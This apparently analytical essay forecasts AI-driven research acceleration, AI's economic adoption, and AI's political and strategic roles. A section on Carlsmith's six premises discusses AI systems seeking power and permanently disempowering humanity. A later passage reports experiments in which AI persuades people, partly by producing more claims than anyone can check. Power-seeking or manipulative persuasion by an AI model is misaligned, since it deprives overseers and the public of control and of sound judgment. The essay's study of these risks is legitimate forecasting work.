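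METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the report as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

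Anthropic's published estimates had been rising towards METR's figure of 1.9. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these, which finished training between July and October. METR's figure and the 1.7 come from the same company's index and mostly the same models, so METR's figure extends the earlier estimate rather than independently confirming it.

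METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which rules out one of the better alternative explanations. When Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend in the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-off jump in computing power, since the model cost about five times as much to use. He also suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up.

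The catching-up explanation has held up better. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25 percent higher, recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9. The index also favours tasks that a program can check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. But METR notes that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

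### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

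In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. This is a good explanation of the acceleration since 2024, but a weaker one for Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well inside METR's baseline period.

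The public can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says readers must therefore rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He is probably right, but this means the most important number in the debate rests on the opinion of a small team whose members disagreed about how to read the evidence.

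The staff surveys are public but hard to use. In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. In the small model above, 12 times the productivity gives an overall pace of 2.2, so the polls don't contradict METR, although their figure is much larger. METR gives the polls very little weight. In describing its own survey on AI use at work, METR (2026) explains that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions in its February risk report.

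Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. AI can thus double the pace of research while people still make the choices, so a high figure for acceleration is evidence that a consequential actor may arrive sooner, but doesn't by itself show that one exists.

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't think its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, goes further and thinks Anthropic has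 passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (in a comment quoted by thezvi).

McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) lists a TechCrunch headline, published by 24 November, saying that Anthropic warned it was "very close to RSI capability". The warning deserves attention because Anthropic has the best data, but "very close" is not a measurement, and forecasters should wait for a number before changing a date because of it.

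### How the forecasters responded

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues converted its findings into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Taking 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 reproduces this figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If the total acceleration were 1.3, the same share would give 1.24.

In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although it had been behind on the broader grading in August. If METR is right, the revision at the end of 2025, which assumed smaller gains before coding was fully automated, seems to have moved in the wrong direction.

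All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, depending on the author. They based the new dates on several calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main weakness |
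|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Nobody measures research taste directly |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff probably overestimate it |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on when automation began to matter |
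| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Very few runs match |

Four of the five estimates fall in 2027, but they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so an error in its index or surveys would shift several of them together. The first three also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they would be too late if that speed-up is large.

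The last method runs the full causal model many times with different plausible inputs and discards every run in which AI isn't speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Among the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the predicted dates later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the runs that match November alone.

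Discarding runs in this way treats METR's estimate as certain and the structure of the model as correct. Suppose a forecaster really believes that there is only a 4 percent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more. She thinks METR would report such a figure in 60 percent of the cases where it is true and, because the evidence is so hard to interpret, in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. After reading the report, her probability should be

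$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 0.2$$

She would still think METR was probably wrong. The percentages for METR are invented, but anyone who accepts its estimate outright must have had very little trust in the model's 4 percent. Such distrust is sensible after a surprise like this, and it is also a reason to distrust the February date, which comes from the same model.

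In the median run that matches, AI also had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. According to McCandlish, however, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Both claims can be true if typical researchers don't make those contributions either, but together they suggest that the model has a flaw. The authors looked for it and reached no strong conclusion.

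Some forecasters expected more acceleration than the model predicted. thezvi thinks the report should have surprised nobody who had listened to the companies. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. These forecasters were less surprised in November, which counts in their favour, but that is only one good prediction about one company.

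A forecaster outside this group can reasonably take METR's result as strong evidence for earlier dates while keeping a much wider range than the table suggests. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that finding. The forecast depends heavily on whether that finding is right. In the small model above, if software improvements get harder to find as quickly as AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic could keep progressing at twice its old speed for years without accelerating further.

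The condition that nobody deliberately slows down has also begun to fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company may extend the delay in January and that smaller-scale research will continue. At twice the historical pace, a complete six-week halt would lose about three months of progress at the old rate. Because some research will continue, the six-week delay will set progress back by less than that.

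## Forecasting when AI takes on a large economic role

Faster research gives companies better AI systems, but the companies still have to decide what work to give them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company at that point. Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. A forecaster has to explain how AI revenue can be this high without a large effect on either before predicting how long that will last.

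### From a feasible task to a signed contract

An AI system usually takes on an economic role in four steps. It becomes able to do a task, and then to do it more cheaply than a person. A firm then reorganises its work around the system. Finally, someone lets the system spend money or sign contracts without prior approval.

The cost of checking largely determines when AI becomes cheaper. Suppose a person charges $h$ for a task, an agent's attempt costs $c$, checking the attempt costs $v$, and the person redoes the work whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, using it saves money when $c + v + (1-p)h < h$, or

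$$p > \frac{c+v}{h}$$

Suppose an agent attempts a $200 task, each attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $50. The agent has to succeed 30 percent of the time to break even. If checking costs $150, it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. If nobody checks and each mistake costs the firm $10,000, it needs a success rate above 98.1 percent. A firm can therefore sensibly use an agent that usually fails, as an assistant whose work is checked, while refusing to let one that succeeds 97 percent of the time work alone.

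The third step, reorganisation, took longest in the electrification of American factories, the historical case that the economist Paul David made famous. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in these factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

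In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners added electric motors that each turned a section of shaft. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one department no longer stopped the rest. But this generally required building a new factory when the old one still worked.

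Factory owners waited to switch from steam to electricity because they had already paid for their steam factories. For example, if an old steam factory cost $100 per unit of output to run, and a new electric one cost $80 to run plus $30 for construction, switching would cost the owner an extra $10 per unit. Someone building from scratch would still choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $130 per unit, including construction. A firm's software, procedures and trained staff are a similar investment, so new firms may reorganise around AI well before established ones do.

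The delay in electricity's effects depended partly on prices and wages. David and Wright note that the price of power fell substantially after 1914–1917 and that industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before. The end of mass immigration had made labour scarce. A forecaster who applies electricity's 40-year delay to AI should ask whether prices and wages are similar in AI's case.

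### Whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They think the speed at which people, organisations and laws can change will limit adoption. They expect particular caution in work where mistakes can kill people, because developers there have to learn from real use, which takes time.

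The opposing argument is that electricity is a poor comparison once AI can replace a worker outright. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system could read the firm's email and plan the new factory. If it could also join meetings and use the same software as everyone else, it could take over a job much as a new employee would, and the firm might need to change very little. A professional forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects companies built around AI to displace older ones, though over several years. The forecaster's benchmark is the number of people who processed photographs, which fell by half between 2010 and 2015. That was a decline of only about 13 percent a year, even though the technology behind the job was practically obsolete.

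The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about agents that need people to arrange the work around them, as most agents in 2026 do. In Hong's test on real tasks at Epoch, no model met the standard for an employee. If a model did meet it, the electricity comparison would probably overstate the delay for jobs done entirely on a computer.

Even a perfect substitute for an employee would have to earn authority. Firms don't let new employees sign million-dollar contracts in their first week, and they have good reason to test an agent first. After $n$ purchases without a disaster, a firm can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of disasters is below about $3/n$. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 purchases without a disaster. A firm that makes 2,000 purchases a year would need 15 years, but a vendor that pools records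 from 1,000 such firms would need less than a week. Pooling could therefore make this last step much shorter, but it works less well against fraud, because swindlers who find a weakness will use it on every firm at once.

### Revenue and the bend in the curve

According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show whether they are paying for help with emails or for an agent that runs a department.

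Extrapolating revenue also quickly leads to absurd results. Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year and its revenue grows tenfold every year. It would earn $650 billion after one year, $6.5 trillion after two and $65 trillion after three. About three months later, its annual revenue would pass the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Growth has to slow before then, and the forecast depends on the revenue level at which it slows.

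A simple way to add the bend is to assume a ceiling $K$. If revenue starts at $R_0$ and would grow tenfold a year with no ceiling, then after $t$ years it is

$$R(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/R_0 - 1)\,10^{-t}}$$

| Ceiling | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $220 billion | $290 billion | $299 billion |
| $3 trillion | $544 billion | $2.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
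| $30 trillion | $638 billion | $5.4 trillion | $20.5 trillion |

If workers receive about half of world output, the ceilings of $3 trillion and $30 trillion equal about 5 percent and 50 percent of what they earn. After one year, revenue under the two ceilings differs by only 17 percent, so a year of very fast growth would hardly help anyone tell a large new industry from one that replaces half of all paid work.

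The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as which jobs AI can do and how much of the saving AI companies can keep. If competition pushes the price of AI labour down to a tenth of the wage, AI could do 10 percent of the world's work while AI companies earn revenue equal to only 1 percent of the world's wages.

### What adoption and employment data show

The best regular data on AI use by American firms come from a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the share of firms that had used AI at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied charts the same survey, gives 24.6 percent for late September and early October.

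In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable with the newer ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms' adoption slowing. Under the new question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that report using AI has risen steadily to 40.7 percent.

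Other surveys produce much higher numbers, mostly because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from around the end of 2025, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. In the executive survey behind *Firm Data on AI*, 69 percent of firms used AI. The figure was 86 percent among graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, who are not a representative sample (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

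Few of these firms have reorganised around AI. In the Census data, 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs graduates had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18 percent of the AI users had agents. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

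Firms' own forecasts deserve some weight. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes research comparing firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. The two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. In 2023, firms expected the share of AI users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. By late 2025, their forecasts were close to the outcome. But the researchers often found no clear link between firms' reasons for adopting AI and later economic results, so a plan to automate work is much weaker evidence than a plan to buy software.

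Tests on paid remote work come closer to measuring whether AI can replace workers. The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so that number is out of date, but the test is still a good measure of whether AI can deliver a whole piece of work.

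Job losses from AI may appear first among young workers, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but no strong connection with whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the declines but doesn't rule it out, since a firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. Even if AI did cause the declines, they would not show that it had gained any authority.

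### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey meant to separate people's views about AI from their views about the economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took respondents about eight hours on average.

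Respondents forecast economic growth and employment, then forecast them again under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

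| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

About 62 percent of American adults are now in the labour force, and the economists forecast a fall to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to ageing and other trends.

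They also found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will exist. A rough calculation with the economists' figures, treating medians as averages, illustrates how much the first disagreement can affect growth forecasts. The economists give the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability and forecast growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario and 2.5 percent overall, which implies about 2.3 percent in the other two. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50 percent lifts the overall forecast to only 2.9 percent. If the probability stays at 14 percent but rapid progress means 10 percent growth, the forecast rises to 3.4 percent.

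Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, spread slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5 percent two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks.

A better defence is that the work AI can't do would limit total output. If AI made half of all work instant and the other half stayed as slow as before, output could only double. Doubling over 25 years would add 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. With 90 percent of work instant, output could grow tenfold, which would add 9.6 points a year. The economists' rapid scenario adds one point, which is what would happen if AI made only about 22 percent of work instant. That seems too low if robots and software can do most jobs cheaply, unless laws or customers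 prevent firms from using them.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate for current AI uses similar reasoning. He multiplies the share of work that AI can affect (about 20 percent) by the share of that work worth automating within ten years (about 23 percent) and by the average cost saving (about 14 percent). The result is a gain of roughly 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Karger and colleagues cite another study with gains of up to 1.3 points a year. Readers can apply the formula to future systems by changing its three inputs, which is more informative than comparing the final numbers.

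Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the sample included just two well-known economists. The forecasts also predate most of the AI progress of 2026. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1 percent of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. Todd reports that a similar measure had already reached 5.7 percent by the end of 2025, and another increase of the same proportion would take it to 9.7 percent.

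Metaculus' *Labor Automation Tournament* is an open competition to forecast the labour market, with 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes. On 18 October 2026, its median forecast was that American employment would be 3.3 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025. The middle half of the distribution ran from a fall of 12.8 percent to a rise of 3.5 percent. Forecasters expected 11 percent fewer software developers, 13 percent more nurses and unemployment of about 12 percent among new graduates.

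The official projection, by contrast, is growth of about 3 percent (Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*). Metaculus treats that projection as describing an economy with little AI, which would mean that AI accounts for the difference of about six points. But when Metaculus asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, the median forecast was still a fall of 0.8 percent. By this comparison, further AI progress accounts for only 2.5 points of the difference. AI that already exists may explain part of the rest, or the forecasters may think the official projection is too high. The two questions were also answered by different groups, one of 53 people and the other of 40.

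Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a "wage paradox" in these forecasts, which combine fewer jobs with higher wages. One possible explanation is that low-paid jobs disappear first, which would increase the median wage of the remaining workers even if nobody got a raise.

### What interest rates can show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look for a forecast in financial markets instead. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, interest rates after inflation would be high. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings. In the standard model, the real interest rate $r$ is

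$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of their consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent.

Suppose everyone were certain that growth would be 2 percent for ten years and 10 percent for the next twenty. The 30-year real interest rate would be about 8.3 percent, the average of the short-term real rates over that period. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2.5 percent, so investors as a group clearly did not expect such growth.

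The argument is much weaker against people who think rapid growth is merely possible. If investors gave rapid growth a 10 percent chance and expected 2 percent growth otherwise, the 30-year rate in the same model would be 3.3 percent, only 0.3 points higher than if they gave it no chance. A 50 percent chance would raise the rate to 4.7 percent. The effect is small because a fixed payment is worth more to people if growth is slow and they are poorer, so the slow-growth outcome counts more in the price. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide a rise of 0.3 points.

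Critics also doubt that expectations would affect rates in this way. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Investors who expect transformative AI may control too little money to move the market, and a bet on long-term rates can lose money for years before it pays off. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts if each release made transformative AI seem closer. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors aren't confident that transformation is imminent, but they can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of it.

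### AI as an input and AI as a party to a deal

An AI system is an input when a person uses it to produce or decide something. It is a party to a transaction when its own choice commits money or goods and someone else deals with it. A supplier then has to persuade the system to buy, even if the law treats its owner as the buyer.

Nearly all the usual indicators measure inputs, such as spending on AI, rather than how much AI systems are allowed to decide. A manufacturer might pay $1 million a year for an AI agent and then let it choose suppliers for $50 million of parts. AI companies' revenue would include only the $1 million. The Census survey would count the manufacturer as one firm that uses AI, both before and after the agent began choosing suppliers. A bank that buys chatbots for 10,000 employees may contribute far more to AI revenue without letting any AI system make purchases.

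Evidence about agents as buyers is thin. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT, but its trial with Walmart had underwhelming results, according to an opinion article in the Observer. Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot in its own app. About half of the app's users have tried Sparky, and their average orders are 35 percent larger than those of non-users, although people with longer shopping lists may be more likely to use it. In both cases the shopper normally makes the final choice, so the AI is closer to an input. The article also mentions agents that hire people for physical errands through sites such as TaskRabbit. Those agents are closer to parties, but the article gives no figures for how often this happens.

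Large firms may well let AI sell before they let it make major purchases. A firm can change a bad price within minutes of noticing it and loses money only on the sales already made, but a firm that pays a dishonest supplier may never recover the money. Software already sets many prices, so a forecaster would need to look for AI systems that negotiate terms or choose customers.

For purchases, she should count the money as well as the orders. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion a year and lets agents place any order below $5,000 without approval. Such orders make up 6 percent of its spending, and agents handle 40 percent of them by value. The agents then control 2.4 percent of the firm's spending, or $240 million. Even if they handled every small order, they would control only 6 percent, below the 20 percent threshold in the draft question about S&P 500 companies. The firm would have to raise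 the $5,000 limit to reach that threshold, so the limits that firms set are probably a better early sign of an AI buyer's importance than the number of orders it places.

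## Forecasting political and strategic roles

Political influence leaves fewer records than economic influence, for which a researcher could collect the spending limits that firms set for AI systems that make purchases. No statistics office counts the decisions that ministers copy from an AI system, and armed forces keep many of their procedures secret. There are only about 200 national governments, so a major change may at first produce two or three cases, too few for a trend line. Forecasters instead break a role into the conditions it requires and look for evidence on each one in experiments, laws, tests of dangerous abilities and reported incidents.

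### Multiplying conditions

To hold a political or strategic role, an AI system needs the ability to do the work and access to the necessary information and equipment. It also needs authority, or some means of acting without it, and nobody must be able and willing to stop it. Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold:

$$P(\text{role}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{access} \mid \text{ability}) \times P(\text{authority} \mid \text{both}) \times P(\text{no effective opposition} \mid \text{all three})$$

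The example below uses invented probabilities for the draft question of whether a G20 government will let an AI system award $1 billion of public money by the end of 2032.

| Condition | Probability, given the ones above it |
|---|---|
| An AI system can assess applications about as well as officials do | 90% |
| A G20 government connects it to the applicants' files and the payment system | 70% |
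| The government lets it make the awards without approval | 30% |
| Courts, parliament and auditors let it run for a year | 60% |

The product is about 11 percent. If the system were certain to have the ability, the product would rise only to 13 percent, whereas doubling the chance that it gets the authority would double the product. The forecaster should therefore study administrative law rather than benchmarks.

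The table covers only one route to influence. Even if the government withholds authority, officials might sign almost everything the system proposes. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they do, and an 80 percent chance that nobody stops them. This second route adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 14 percentage points, which raises the chance that AI effectively decides who gets the money to 25 percent. Fewer than half of those cases would resolve the question as Yes.

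### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns AI systems taking power without permission. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which such systems permanently disempower humanity. A group of superforecasters reviewed the argument in 2023 and gave their own estimates.

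| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
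| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5 percent. His first four premises alone give 14 percent, which is more relevant here because systems that did $1 trillion of damage would be consequential actors even if people regained control. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. Such a gap can arise because each group figure summarises different people's answers, so a product of group figures may not reflect the group's opinion.

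Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he uses a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith had given the premises 65, 35 and 20 percent, while Soares gives them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Most of this gap comes from a disagreement about AI, especially how hard it is to make safe, so rearranging the premises wouldn't remove it.

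But Soares also argues that splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities biases the final estimate downward. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so the estimate falls as an author adds steps. For example, six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent.

The standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent. The Alignment Forum entry *multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75 percent. That gap is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's eventual victory, since unlikely things happen. Scientific American's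 *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* attributes the mistake to ignoring the dependence between stages. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than he looked, so he should have a better chance at the fifth.

Multiplying the average probabilities of several conditions can understate the chance that AI systems will meet all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will trust AI systems. If they do, access, authority and lack of opposition each independently have an 80 percent chance, and if they don't, each has a 20 percent chance. The average for each condition is 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 percent. The correct chance of all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26 percent.

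Carlsmith had listed these dangers himself, and he calls his result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. In reply to Soares, he adds that some claims do require several unlikely events, such as a prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes, just after you win the lottery. For those claims, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the events.

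Chains of premises can also push an estimate up. If each step in a six-step argument has a true probability of 70 percent and the forecaster says 80, her overall estimate will be 26 percent instead of 12. Such errors are likely when a story is vivid or when she discusses it mainly with people who already believe it. Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worrying about AI, and that his scenario feels like a very specific way for things to go. The evidence for a premise may also be weaker than it looks. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results that are supposed to prove that agents with many different goals will seek power. If those results are flawed, forecasters have one less reason to be confident that AI systems will seek power, though the systems still might.

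Carlsmith's answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high inputs, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The most useful check, which Soares recommends, is to write a chain of steps for the opposite outcome as well. If the chains for AI control and continued human control each have five steps at 50 percent, each outcome gets a 3 percent chance, leaving 94 percent of the probability unexplained.

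### Power that people hand over

Officials, parties and armed forces can delegate decisions to an AI system. Armed forces already delegate some decisions to simpler machines where people would react too slowly. The Phalanx gun, which entered service on American warships in 1980, can shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. It follows its designers' rules and so fails the test of choice, but its use suggests that armed forces will first delegate decisions to AI where a delay of seconds is fatal.

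An AI system could gain political influence by persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

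| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place.

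AI's lead in persuasion seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so AI may persuade largely by producing more material than anyone can examine.

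In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the share of the bonus they donated by 21 percentage points, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7.

These are strong results about ability, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects mostly faded. When they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. They also couldn't detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

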